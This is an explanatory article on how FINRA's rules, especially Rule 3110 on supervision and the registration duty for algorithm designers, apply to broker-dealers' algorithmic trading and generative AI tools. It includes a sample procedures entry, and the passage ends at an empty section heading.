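# FINRA supervision duties for algorithmic trading and generative AI tools

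## What FINRA is and how its rules reach automated systems

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that writes rules for brokerage firms in the United States, examines them and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, oversees its work. Brokerage firms have used computer programs to generate and route orders for decades. Many now also use generative AI tools, which produce text or other content in response to prompts, and some are trying out AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

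FINRA regulates firms' use of algorithmic trading and generative AI tools mainly through general duties, above all the duty to supervise, rather than through a separate rulebook. It holds firms and named people responsible for what their software does. How far these duties reach depends on who must obey FINRA and which of its publications are legally binding.

### Who has to join

A broker is in the business of trading securities for other people, and a dealer is in the business of trading them for its own account. Many firms do both, so they are usually called broker-dealers. Someone who only invests personal savings is neither. The SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008) sets out a test based on activity: whether the business solicits or executes trades, whether its pay depends on the deal, and whether it handles customers' money. Using software does not exempt a business from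 this test, and people who operate or control an electronic trading platform may also need to register.

Before it opens, a broker-dealer needs SEC registration, qualified staff, and membership of a self-regulatory organization, a body of industry members that writes and enforces rules for them under a government agency's oversight. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (text on govinfo), the SEC's order granting registration takes effect only once the firm has joined a registered securities association, unless the firm trades solely on an exchange to which it belongs or the SEC has exempted it. FINRA was the only such association when the SEC (2023) last tightened the exemption, so most firms must accept FINRA's rules to stay in the business. No law requires companies that build or use AI in general to join a comparable organization.

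The 2023 change matters particularly for automated trading because high-speed automated traders were among the firms using the older exemption. That exemption let some dealers stay outside FINRA while trading their own money without limit, both off exchanges and on exchanges they had not joined. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, described a group of these firms with monthly volume in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The SEC left exemptions only for firms that carry no customer accounts and belong to at least one exchange. Outside their own exchanges, exempt firms can make only two narrow types of trade: orders that an exchange routes elsewhere to comply with price-protection rules, and the stock half of a combined stock-and-option order.

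At the end of 2025, FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives, the people it licenses to do securities business. The 155 largest firms, with at least 500 representatives each, account for 83% of registrations, while 1,495 firms have ten representatives or fewer. The same supervision rule covers them all, which helps explain why FINRA asks for a system that suits each firm's business and does not prescribe a single design.

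### How FINRA makes a binding rule

FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* describes a not-for-profit membership organization that is funded mainly by fees and has a board of industry and public governors. FINRA is not part of the government, but its rules gain legal force through the SEC.

By FINRA's account of its ten-step rulemaking process, staff draft a proposal and usually take it to advisory committees, then to the board. The board can authorize a first round of public comment, typically one to two months, or send the proposal straight to the SEC. The SEC publishes it in the *Federal Register* and generally takes comments for 21 days. It generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide whether the proposal is consistent with the Exchange Act and approve or disapprove it. Some limited types of change take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. After an approval,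 FINRA issues a notice with the text and the effective date.

SEC Rule 19b-4 prevents FINRA from avoiding this procedure by calling a new duty an interpretation of an old one. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a self-regulatory organization's stated policy, practice or interpretation counts as a proposed rule change unless it is "reasonably and fairly implied by an existing rule" or concerns only the organization's own administration. FINRA may therefore explain what its existing rules require of a firm that uses AI, but it must submit any further requirement to the SEC as a proposed rule change.

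### What FINRA can do to a firm or a person

Most contact between FINRA and its members is routine. FINRA examines firms on a cycle and is moving certain lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, with risk monitoring in between (FINRA 2026). Rule 8210 lets its staff demand documents and testimony. Each year FINRA reviews about 70,000 member communications and asks for revisions in up to 9,000 notices. Some problems end at this stage with an informal fix.

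FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) lists three bodies of law that it enforces: its own rules, those of the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (which cover state and local government bonds), and the federal securities laws. The Exchange Act requires a securities association to discipline members and their associated persons for violations. An associated person is anyone who works for or controls a member firm in its securities business, and the SEC includes independent contractors as well as employees.

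FINRA can censure or fine a firm, restrict its activities, suspend it, or expel it. It can fine or suspend an individual, or bar them from working with any member firm. Because membership is compulsory, a bar keeps a person out of almost the whole brokerage industry, and expulsion usually ends a firm's brokerage business. FINRA cannot imprison anyone. A firm or person can contest the charges before a hearing panel, appeal within FINRA, and then take the case to the SEC and a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case.

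### Which documents bind

FINRA has published a lot about algorithms and AI, but only a small part of it is binding. Firms, their lawyers and the trade press often discuss binding and non-binding material together, which makes the rules look more detailed than they are.

A FINRA rule ranks just below the statutes and the SEC's own rules. Breaking it is a violation for which FINRA can impose sanctions.

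FINRA issues regulatory notices to announce rules that the SEC has approved, to ask for comment on proposals, and to give guidance. Notices of the first type bring new duties, but those duties come from the rule being announced. Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), is guidance on generative AI. In it, FINRA disclaimed any new requirement and any new interpretation of an existing one. A closing note adds that the rule language prevails if a reader misunderstands the notice.

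When guidance uses the word "must", the source of the requirement needs checking. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, on algorithmic trading, says firms "must have appropriate policies and procedures" for reviewing and testing their algorithms, which is an application of the existing duty to supervise. The notice then gives a long list of "suggested effective practices" that firms "should consider". Skipping one of these is not in itself a violation, but the list is not a safe harbor, since FINRA warned that a firm could adopt the practices and still fall short of its obligations.

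The annual oversight report carries less authority. For each topic, FINRA identifies the relevant rules and summarizes what its staff found in recent oversight work. The 2026 edition, published on December 9, 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client update from the law firm Debevoise. Almazora reported that the 2027 edition makes concrete suggestions for agents, including detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Neither edition creates a requirement, but both are useful to firms because they show what examiners have been finding and are likely to ask about.

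A blog post has the least weight. On January 27, 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, published one on AI agents that added no duties. It outlined how firms were starting to use these agents and asked members to share their approaches, as covered in InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

Settled disciplinary cases are hard to place in this order because a settlement imposes a binding sanction on the firm or person who signs it but sets no precedent for anyone else. The signer typically accepts the findings without admitting or denying them, and no tribunal has tested the argument. Other firms can still use settlements as evidence of how enforcement staff apply a general rule to particular facts. These cases also inform the guidance. FINRA drew the practices in Notice 15-09 largely from its examinations and investigations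 of algorithmic trading firms, several of which had ended in settlements.

The non-binding material matters in practice because the binding standard is open-ended. A firm's supervisory system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, and a firm that ignored a published warning will find it harder to argue that its design was reasonable. The table lists the main steps so far and the legal force of each.

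| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | SEC adopts the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires risk controls on orders before they reach a market | Binding SEC rule |
| December 1, 2014 | Rule 3110, on supervision, takes effect in place of an older rule from FINRA's predecessor, the NASD | Binding FINRA rule |
| March 2015 | Notice 15-09, on supervising algorithmic trading | Guidance |
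| January 2017 | Duty to register takes effect for designers of algorithmic trading strategies | Binding FINRA rule |
| June 27, 2024 | Notice 24-09, on generative AI | Guidance |
| December 9, 2025 | 2026 oversight report, with FINRA's first guidance on AI agents | No new requirements |
| July 2026 | Notice 26-14, a proposal that would change the rules on retail communications | Proposal, not yet binding |
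| December 7, 2026 | 2027 oversight report, as Almazora reported that day | No new requirements |

FINRA said in its policy agenda of October 12, 2026 that it was drafting guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools, after a September roundtable with interested parties. It gave the timing only as the fourth quarter of 2026 "and following". It also planned to file the communications proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. If the SEC took its full 240 days, a decision could come as late as early 2028.

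### Technology neutrality

So far, no binding FINRA rule deals specifically with generative AI. FINRA holds that its existing rules apply anyway because they are technology neutral, meaning that the same rule governs a piece of work whether a person or a program does it. FINRA gave the example of messages to the public, which must meet the same content standards whether a human or a technology tool generates the text.

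In a 1989 notice, FINRA's predecessor told firms that their supervisory systems had to cover all aspects of their securities business, including trading. When algorithms began generating much of that trading, FINRA could apply existing rules without creating a new duty. In Notice 15-09, it cited rules such as those against fictitious quotes and manipulative trades, along with the general obligation to supervise.

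FINRA's general rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, but it has added a few specific to automation where it thought the general ones left a gap. One requires algorithm designers to register. FINRA's policy on self-trades (a firm unintentionally trading with itself) also requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of such trades from a single algorithm or from related ones. FINRA has not ruled out more specific rules for AI. In Notice 24-09, it invited comments on how its rules might change and offered to interpret them for firms unsure how they apply to a particular AI use.

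Technology-neutral rules apply to new types of software immediately, but they give firms little specific instruction. A compliance officer reviewing an AI agent for approval must work out what reasonable supervision of it would involve, using a standard that does not mention agents.

The duty therefore always falls on a firm or a person, not on the software, which cannot join FINRA, pass a qualification examination, pay a fine or serve a suspension. Rule 5210 forbids a member to publish a price quotation "unless such member believes" that it represents a genuine bid or offer. The firm must hold that belief even when an algorithm produces thousands of quotations a minute, and this is hard to claim if the firm does not know what its algorithm is doing. Under Rule 3110, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, firms must assign supervisory work to qualified people, but "Final responsibility for proper supervision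 shall rest with the member."

A broker-dealer remains responsible for how it uses software bought from a vendor. FINRA applies its rules equally to tools a firm builds, tools it licenses, and AI features in products it already uses. The vendor is usually not a FINRA member, so FINRA cannot discipline it. If a purchased tool sends customers misleading messages, FINRA would bring any case against the broker-dealer that used the tool and, where the facts support it, against the people there who were responsible for supervising its use.

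## Setting up supervision under Rule 3110

Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. The system does not have to guarantee compliance, so a firm does not break the rule merely because an employee or a program does something wrong. However, a firm can break the rule before any harm occurs if its system has an obvious gap. Most of the rule is written for firms that supervise people working in offices, so a firm that uses trading algorithms or AI tools has to build the system the rule describes and then work out where the software fits.

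### Written procedures

A firm begins with its written supervisory procedures, which set out who reviews what. FINRA requires firms to "establish, maintain, and enforce" these procedures, so a firm that writes a good procedure but doesn't follow it also violates the rule. An entry such as "Compliance monitors the chatbot" lacks all four details that FINRA's *Supervision*, an overview of the rules, asks for about each review: the individual responsible, the work that person does, how often they do it, and how the firm documents it.

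The procedures must also list the supervisors' titles, registration status, locations and responsibilities. The firm must keep a record, for at least three years, of everyone it has designated as a supervisor and the dates each designation was in effect. Software faults can surface months later, and this record lets an examiner find out who was in charge of an algorithm on the day it failed.

Firms must amend their procedures promptly when the law or their own supervisory system changes, and tell the affected staff. Replacing a human reviewer with a model is such a change, and a vendor's update may be one too if it alters what the reviewer needs to look for. Firms can withhold some details from the people they monitor, since a broker who knew which words triggered an alert could avoid them. *SEC Approves New Supervision Rules* (2014), the FINRA notice that explains Rule 3110, allows firms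 to share the parameters they use to check messages and trades with supervisors only.

### Assigning supervisors

For each type of business that requires broker-dealer registration, the firm designates a registered principal, someone who has passed a supervisory examination and may supervise others. It also assigns every registered person to a particular supervisor. Offices that carry out certain functions, such as executing orders or giving final approval to new accounts, count as offices of supervisory jurisdiction, and each needs a principal who is regularly present in person.

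A firm must make reasonable efforts to determine that its supervisors have the experience or training for the work it assigns them. A principal with twenty years in bond sales may hold every necessary registration and still be unable to tell whether a pricing model is malfunctioning. If the firm puts that person in charge of the model, it should be able to show that the principal has relevant training or can call on technical staff. Each registered person must also attend a compliance meeting or interview at least once a year, where the firm can explain its rules on AI tools. The meeting can be online if the firm makes sure people attend all of it and can ask questions.

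The procedures must prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to anyone they supervise, or having their pay or continued employment determined by such a person. On a trading desk, this means a firm cannot ask a junior risk manager to supervise the head trader who sets the risk manager's bonus. The owner of a profitable algorithm may be the most powerful person on the desk, which puts the same pressure on a supervisor.

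The rule allows an exception when a firm is too small to comply or when a supervisor's position makes compliance impossible, as with the most senior executive, who has nobody above to act as supervisor. The firm must document why it cannot comply and how its arrangement still meets the general standard, but FINRA does not require it to report that it is using the exception. Every firm also needs procedures to keep other conflicts of interest from compromising supervision, including conflicts over the revenue that the supervised person brings in, though it does not have to eliminate every conflict.

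These prohibitions cover only associated persons. A firm does not breach the ban on self-supervision by using the same AI model to draft and check a message, though it would struggle to defend the check as reasonable.

### Reviewing trades and messages

A registered principal must review all transactions in the firm's securities and investment banking business and document the review in writing. No principal could do this trade by trade at a firm whose algorithms trade thousands of times a day. Supplementary material .05, part of the official text of Rule 3110, therefore permits a risk-based review. The firm can skip detailed review of each transaction if its system provides enough information to focus on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risks.

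Software usually does this filtering, and when it does, FINRA says that a principal must review the parameters that select trades for a closer look and document that review. The principal remains responsible for the supervision and for any deficiency in the criteria that keeps the system from being "reasonably designed". Suppose a surveillance program flags trades above $50,000, and a broker churns an elderly customer's account in trades of $45,000. The lack of an alert does not excuse the principal, because reviewing the threshold was part of the principal's job. FINRA took this position in 2014, well before firms had large language models to review trades.

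The firm needs a separate process for spotting insider trading and market manipulation. This process covers the accounts of the firm, its employees and some of their relatives, so it includes trades by the firm's own algorithms, even if no employee chose the trades. The firm must promptly investigate any trade that may be a violation. If it also does investment banking, it must report its investigations to FINRA every quarter, and it has five business days to report one that ends in a finding of insider trading or manipulation.

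Firms must screen incoming and outgoing written correspondence for customer complaints, instructions, money and securities, and for subjects that other rules require them to review. They need to review internal messages only when the messages touch on those subjects. Beyond that, each firm decides how much to review based on risk. A firm that lets staff send some correspondence without review must train them, document the training and check that they comply.

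A registered principal conducts these reviews, and the record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. Merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. The principal may delegate parts of the work to unregistered people, but remains ultimately responsible and must take reasonable steps to ensure they do it properly.

The delegation provision covers only people. FINRA treats the use of a surveillance tool as the supervisor's own "direct exercise of supervision". The supervisor is therefore responsible for what the tool misses, has to understand its limitations, and should consider what further review those limitations make necessary. For messages that the tool screens but does not select, the firm can rely on an electronic log showing that the system reviewed them. The firm can lawfully leave thousands of messages unread by any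 person, provided that its choice of what to flag was reasonable.

Firms must also capture, acknowledge and respond to written customer complaints. A complaint typed into a chatbot is written, so the firm needs a way to get it to the people who handle complaints. FINRA left out oral complaints partly because they are hard to capture. Automatic transcription has since made capturing them much easier, but the duty still covers only written complaints.

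### Inspections, yearly tests and the chief executive's certification

A firm must review its businesses at least once a year. It must annually inspect offices of supervisory jurisdiction and any branch that supervises other locations, and it must inspect other branches at least every three years. It must also inspect locations that do not count as branches, including many home offices, on a regular schedule, which FINRA presumes will be at least every three years. The inspector must not work at the location or report to someone who does, unless the firm is too small to arrange this.

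The inspector's written report must cover the testing of controls over certain activities the office carries out, such as handling customers' funds and changing account details. For every change of address or investment objective, including those an AI tool processes, the firm needs a documented way to confirm the change with the customer, notify the customer or follow up.

Office inspections are a poor way to check software that runs on a central server, because a visit to one branch shows little about how a model behaves for customers nationwide. The annual review of the firm's businesses and the testing that Rule 3120 requires are more useful for that purpose. Inspections can still find employees using AI tools that the firm never approved.

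Under Rule 3120, designated principals test at least annually whether the firm's written procedures are reasonably designed, and the firm amends them when the tests show a need. If a procedure tells a supervisor to check 20 automated decisions a day, the test should show whether the supervisor did this and whether 20 was enough to find the errors that matter. FINRA lets firms choose what to test based on risk, and test samples. Each year, the principals report to senior management on the results, the significant exceptions and any new procedures. Firms with gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year must include additional content in the report.

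Rule 3130 requires the firm to name a chief compliance officer. Each year, the chief executive must certify that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies, and that the two officers have met in the previous 12 months to discuss those processes. A report describing the processes goes to the board and the audit committee. The chief executive does not have to certify that every algorithm works or that the firm has committed no violations, but the certification makes it harder to claim not to know how the firm supervises its software.

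### FINRA's 2026 proposals

FINRA worked on changes to these requirements for part of 2026, mostly to suit people who work from home. The most disputed change concerns remote inspections, in which the firm examines an office's records and interviews its staff without visiting. FINRA first allowed them as temporary relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. The SEC approved a longer trial in an order published in the Federal Register (2023). According to FINRA's *Remote Inspections Pilot Program*, participating firms must, among other conditions, have procedures for escalating significant findings and for supervising brokers with a serious history of misconduct. They must also send FINRA data on their inspections.

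*FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the pilot is due to end on June 30, 2027. In June 2026 FINRA's board approved a proposal to make the pilot permanent, and another that would lengthen the presumed inspection cycle for non-branch locations and change the treatment of homes from which people supervise others. FINRA (2026) said the remote-inspection plan drew on data from the pilot, and its chair, Scott Curtis, said the changes would cut unnecessary costs while continuing to protect investors.

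PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, had already objected to the pilot. It told FINRA that remote inspections create "a significant gap in supervision", particularly for brokers working from homes or remote offices, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Remote FINRA Inspections Raise Misconduct Risk* (2025). Michael Bixby, a critic of the permanent version, made the same point about small remote offices a year later. The objection is strongest where a broker works alone, because an inspector on a video call sees only what the broker chooses to show, and no colleague is there to notice anything else.

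The proposal is not yet in force. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Make Remote Inspections Permanent* (2026) reported in June that the proposal had gone to the SEC, but FINRA was still preparing the filing according to its October agenda, with a target of the fourth quarter. The proposal was not listed in FINRA's *Rule Filings* in late November. If FINRA filed in December and the SEC took its full 240 days, the decision would come after the pilot expired.

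The October agenda gave the same target for the proposal on non-branch locations. A proposed change to Rule 3130 had reached the SEC by late November. The agenda describes it as modifying the annual deadline for the chief executive's certification. FINRA is also considering a broader revision of its supervision rules. It held roundtables on this in the second and third quarters and expects to continue the work into 2027.

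### Applying a rule about people to software

None of these proposals, as FINRA describes them, addresses the main difficulty in applying Rule 3110 to automated systems. The rule requires a firm to supervise "the activities of each associated person", and an algorithm is not an associated person. A firm must assign a supervisor to every registered person, but the rule has no equivalent requirement for programs. On the narrowest reading, a firm could comply by supervising all its staff but not its software.

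Rule 3110's supervision requirements extend to trading done by algorithms. The written procedures must cover the types of business in which the firm engages as well as the activities of its people. Making markets is a type of business, whether a trader or a program sets the quotes. The principal's review extends to all transactions, including those that no human selected, and the annual review also covers the firm's businesses.

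The duty also covers a program indirectly, because the firm must supervise the people who build, run and oversee it. If a firm uses software to quote prices in small-company shares, the developer who wrote it, the trader who runs it and the head of the desk are all associated persons because they work in the firm's securities business. The firm has to check how the trader sets the program's limits and responds to its alerts, and how the developer's changes are tested before release. A separate rule requires some designers of trading algorithms to register. If the program starts entering and canceling orders in a pattern that misleads other traders, FINRA can ask which of these people should have noticed and what the firm had told them to watch for.

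They may each have a good answer. Perhaps the developer tested the code properly, the trader stayed within the limits, and the head of the desk reviewed the daily profit figures as the procedures required. The firm can still be in violation, because it has final responsibility for supervision and gave nobody the job of looking for manipulative patterns.

This indirect approach has worked fairly well for trading algorithms, which usually have an identifiable owner on a trading desk. It is weaker for a general-purpose AI tool that several departments use and a vendor maintains. The vendor's engineers are not normally associated persons of the brokerage firm, so the firm can supervise only its own employees' decisions to buy, configure and rely on the tool. Many methods of supervising people also have no equivalent for software. A firm investigates a job applicant's character and work history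 before applying to register them, and it considers disciplinary records when deciding how closely to supervise someone. Rule 3110 does not require the firm to investigate a model before use or keep a record of its errors. Under the closest provision, the firm must consider "red flags", meaning any signs of irregularities or misconduct, which would surely include repeated bad outputs.

Supervising the people who use software also becomes less effective as the software acts more independently. A trader who launches a fixed strategy has largely decided what it will do, but an employee who asks an AI agent to clear a backlog of account transfers hasn't chosen the individual steps. A supervisor who reviews the employee's request therefore learns little about those steps.

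FINRA is drafting guidance on AI tools that could address part of this by explaining what a reasonable supervisory system looks like. FINRA's *Notices* listed no 2026 notice on the subject as of the start of December. A requirement to register each AI system or put it through a qualification test would be a new rule and would need SEC approval.

Firms can already name a principal in their procedures for each program that affects orders, accounts or customers. Rule 3110 does not explicitly require this, but it is hard to see how a firm could call its supervisory system reasonably designed if it could not say who was responsible for such a program.

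### When a supervisor is personally liable

Rule 3110 imposes its duties on the firm, but FINRA can also charge an individual supervisor. Liability depends on whether the supervisor had been given the responsibility and carried it out reasonably, so not every error makes them liable. A principal who reviewed a tool's criteria, sampled its output and acted on the problems has a good defense even if the tool later fails, but one who signed the review without looking at the criteria does not.

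The position of chief compliance officers is less certain because their usual role is to advise. FINRA explained in Regulatory Notice 22-10 (2022) that a compliance officer is a supervisor under Rule 3110 only if the firm has given the officer supervisory responsibility. The title alone is not enough. The firm can assign that responsibility in its written procedures or in some other way, as when the president asks the compliance officer to take over a particular review. FINRA then considers whether the officer carried out the responsibility reasonably.

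Even when the officer fell short, FINRA considers whether to bring a charge. It is more likely to do so if the officer knew of repeated warning signs and did nothing, or if the failure led to violations that harmed customers or were likely to. It is less likely to do so if the officer had inadequate staff or budget, an unmanageable workload or unclear responsibilities, or tried in good faith to raise the problem with the firm's leaders. FINRA also considers whether it would be more appropriate to charge the firm or another executive.

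The wording of an AI policy can therefore affect who may be liable for failures of supervision. If the procedures say that the compliance officer "advises on" new AI tools, the business head who approves them is probably the supervisor. If they say that the officer "approves and monitors" the tools, the firm has probably given the officer supervisory responsibility, perhaps without meaning to. A compliance officer who accepts that wording should ask for the staff, technical access and authority to do the work, including the power to switch a tool off.

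Under the Exchange Act, the SEC can also penalize someone who failed reasonably to supervise another person who violated the securities laws. Supervisors have a defense if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and they carried out their own duties under those procedures with no reason to think that others were ignoring the procedures. Because this power requires a violation by a supervised person, it is difficult to use where an algorithm caused the harm and no employee broke the law. An inadequate supervisory system violates Rule 3110 even without such a violation.

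### A sample procedures entry

A hypothetical firm receives about 400 online account applications a day. It licenses a tool that compares each application with the applicant's identity documents and scores it from 0 to 100. The tool approves ordinary cash accounts that score at least 80, about 300 a day, and sends the rest to staff. FINRA Rule 4512 requires a partner, officer or manager to sign to show that the firm has accepted an account, so a named person must be responsible for the tool's approvals. The entry might read as follows.

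| Item | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Scope | The tool approves individual cash accounts that score 80 or more. Staff decide all other applications, including every margin and options account. |
| Reviewer | Ruth Hallam, Head of New Accounts, registered principal, Chicago. Peter Osei, also a registered principal, covers her absences. |
| Independence | Hallam does not configure the tool, and her pay does not depend on the number of accounts opened. The chief operating officer supervises her. |
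| Frequency | Every business day. Approved accounts cannot trade until Hallam has finished the review and signed for the batch. |
| Sample | 20 approvals drawn at random, plus every approval that scored from 80 to 84. |
| Method | Hallam compares the documents with the application and makes her own decision before she sees the score. |
| Criteria | Each quarter, and before any change of version or threshold, Hallam reviews what the score measures and where the cut-off lies, and signs a note of her reasons. |
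| Escalation | After one wrong approval, Hallam blocks the account and checks the whole batch. After two within five business days, or any approval of a person on a sanctions list, she switches off automatic approval and tells the chief operating officer and chief compliance officer the same day. Only the chief operating officer can restart it, in writing. |
| Record | Reviewer, date, application numbers, tool version, decisions, reasons and any action taken. The firm keeps the record for six years after the account closes. |
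| Yearly test | A tester from outside the department repeats 100 of Hallam's reviews and reports the results under Rule 3120. |

No rule prescribes these numbers. The right sample size depends on how rare an error the firm needs to find, and 20 random files out of 300 will often miss a fault that affects one application in a hundred. The sample includes the borderline approvals because errors are more likely among them. Hallam's review of the criteria follows what FINRA says about automated review of transactions. Opening an account is not a transaction, but the same reasoning applies because the cut-off determines which applications no employee will examine.

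Suppose that on a Tuesday Hallam finds an approved application whose proof of address is in someone else's name. She blocks the account, checks the other approvals in the batch and finds a second with the same fault. That makes two errors within five business days, so she switches off automatic approval and staff take over the queue. The chief operating officer learns from the vendor that an update the previous Thursday had stopped the tool from comparing names on utility bills. Because the daily record includes the tool's version, the firm can identify and recheck every account approved since the update. Hallam had not reviewed the new version's criteria because nobody had told her it existed. Before restarting the tool, the firm changes its contract to require the vendor to give notice of updates, and adds a daily check of the version number to the procedure.

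## Deciding which algorithm designers must register

Under Rule 3110, each firm decides who supervises its trading algorithms. FINRA also requires some of the people who build these algorithms to register as Securities Traders, the category for people who trade shares and similar securities. They must pass the same exams as those traders and take yearly courses.

The registration duty is in Rule 1220(b)(4), part of FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*. It began as an amendment to NASD Rule 1032(f) and took effect on January 30, 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. FINRA moved it to Rule 1220 in October 2018, so older notices and law-firm memos cite it by its NASD number.

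### Four questions

A person has to register if the answer to all four of these questions is yes.

1. Is the system an algorithmic trading strategy?
2. Does it trade equity, preferred or convertible debt securities?
3. Is the person associated with a member firm?
4. Is that person primarily responsible for the strategy's design, development or significant modification, or for supervising or directing that work from day to day?

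Whether a designer must register depends first on whether the system can send orders. FINRA's definition covers any automated system that creates or routes orders, or related messages such as cancellations, but not one that only forwards complete orders to a market. Examples in its SEC filing, published in the Federal Register (2016), include arbitrage between an index fund and other securities, automatic hedging, programs that cut a large order into small pieces to avoid moving the price, and strategies that trade more aggressively as volume rises. Software that only suggests trades or portfolios is covered only if its suggestions can be turned into orders, either by the software itself or through a linked router. A language model that recommends trades for a person to enter is therefore outside the rule, while an AI agent that places orders by itself fits the definition.

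Equity includes options on shares. An algorithm that trades only Treasury securities or ordinary corporate bonds does not trigger the duty to register. The duty applies to designers whether or not the orders go to an exchange, whereas human traders need this registration only if they trade away from an exchange.

The third question excludes most people at outside software companies, since they do not work for the brokerage firm, but not the firm's own technology staff. FINRA considers what a person does with the algorithm and refused to exempt whole job categories such as infrastructure developers.

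Firms have the most trouble with the fourth question, because many people contribute to an algorithm. Only those "primarily" responsible must register, which excludes most contributors, including staff who connect a finished algorithm to the firm's systems and test the links. A committee may propose and approve a strategy, with salespeople describing what clients want and analysts describing trends. Its members do not all have to register, as long as the firm designates one registered person as primarily responsible for defining what the strategy must do.

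A code change is generally a significant modification if it affects the strategy's logic and functioning. FINRA's example is a change to the benchmark a strategy uses, such as an index. Switching market data suppliers generally would not count.

### Examinations and yearly courses

A designer must pass two exams, the Securities Industry Essentials (SIE), which covers industry basics, and the Series 57, which is for traders. A member firm must sponsor anyone who takes the Series 57. It has 50 questions, 41 on trading activities and nine on records, trade reporting and settlement, according to FINRA's *Series 57*. The topics in FINRA's *Series 57 Outline* include insider trading and manipulative schemes such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they are filled. Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring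 brokers* that candidates who fail the SIE will be able to retake it sooner from January 19, 2027.

A principal who supervises Securities Traders must also register as a Securities Trader Principal. This requires registering as a Securities Trader and passing the General Securities Principal examination.

FINRA originally planned for designers to take its continuing education courses every three years. Since 2023 all registered people have had to complete them annually, by December 31. FINRA (2026) reminded firms that anyone who misses the deadline automatically becomes inactive, and an inactive designer may not do work that requires registration. Firms must also run their own training program, based on a written plan that they review at least once a year.

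The courses cover market rules, not programming. In 2026, FINRA assigned Securities Traders a course on order types and quotations. FINRA's *Potential 2027 Regulatory Element Topics* (2026), a provisional list from June, included two topics on market access controls, which are directly relevant to people who build trading systems. FINRA reported that its board approved a proposal in June that addresses the course load of people with several registrations. This could help a designer who holds other registrations.

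### Why FINRA wanted designers to register

In March 2015, FINRA requested comment on requiring algorithm designers to register, in *Regulatory Notice 15-06*. It reasoned that an algorithm does much the same work as a human trader. A person who bought and sold shares for a firm off-exchange had to pass an examination on the trading rules, but someone who wrote a program to do the same thing did not. FINRA was concerned that some designers did not know the rules well enough and might therefore write algorithms that broke them.

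FINRA had seen algorithms send orders without checking their accuracy, flood markets with messages, and make wash sales, in which the buyer and seller are effectively the same. Others failed to mark orders as short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares, or to locate shares to borrow before selling. A programmer could easily cause some of these faults without meaning to mislead anyone. A programmer who isn't told that short sales must be marked may leave out the marker, and the program will then repeat the mistake on every short sale.

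In the 2016 filing, FINRA also raised the concern that some designers might try to avoid accountability by claiming that nobody required them to know the firm's obligations under securities law. Registration would make that claim much harder to defend.

### Objections, and what FINRA changed

Six people and organizations commented on the 2015 proposal, and FINRA summarized their letters in the Federal Register filing. Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, made the broadest objection. It argued that registration would discourage good developers from working on trading algorithms at FINRA firms and leave the work to less qualified people, which could make markets less stable. It thought strong system controls were the most effective protection. It also suggested training technology staff without registering them, and having unregistered staff work under a chaperone.

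FINRA agreed that controls were critical but replied that an algorithm can work exactly as its programmer intended and still break the law. For example, if the design allows orders that are not genuine offers to trade, an engineer would find no malfunction. This is a good argument for teaching designers the rules but a weaker one for an examination, since a firm could teach the same material itself. FINRA said that in-house training was not a suitable substitute for registration but did not explain why.

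The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, supported registration but wanted FINRA to accept alternatives to the Series 57 exam, such as the Series 7 for general brokers. FINRA kept the Series 57, which it considered the best match for the work. The group also asked FINRA to cover partly automated systems, which it thought could cause the same problems. FINRA declined, preferring to start with systems that send orders without material human intervention, and said it would reconsider once it had some experience. The definition has not changed since, and FINRA's June 2026 policy agenda listed no plan to change the designer rule.

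Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested concentrating on the firms that could affect the market most, and making new rules temporary because technology changes quickly. FINRA rejected both ideas. It thought everyone who did the work should be qualified, and said regular reviews would keep the examination and courses current.

IEX, which ran a trading venue, had more success. It asked FINRA to apply the registration duty only to supervisors who manage the work from day to day, and FINRA added that limit to the rule. It also asked about smart order routers, which may split a customer's order into smaller "child" orders, and FINRA confirmed that these count as algorithmic trading strategies. The table compares the 2015 proposal with the current rule.

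| Point | 2015 proposal | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| System | Generates and routes orders, or sends them for routing | Generates or routes orders |
| Simple routers | Excluded in the notice, but not in the proposed rule text | The rule excludes systems that only forward complete orders to a market |
| Supervisors | Anyone responsible for supervising or directing the work | Only those responsible for doing so from day to day |
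| Staff | Associated persons who meet FINRA's definition of a "representative" | Any associated person with the listed responsibilities |

A representative is someone engaged in the firm's securities business. Before the last change, a programmer might have argued that writing software did not qualify, but the current wording makes that argument much less useful.

The SEC (2016) approved the rule on April 7, 2016, after receiving one more letter. In it, the Association of Registration Management supported the proposal but asked for a fuller definition of algorithmic trading and enough time to identify the affected staff. FINRA announced the approval in Regulatory Notice 16-21.

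### Applying the rule to five cases

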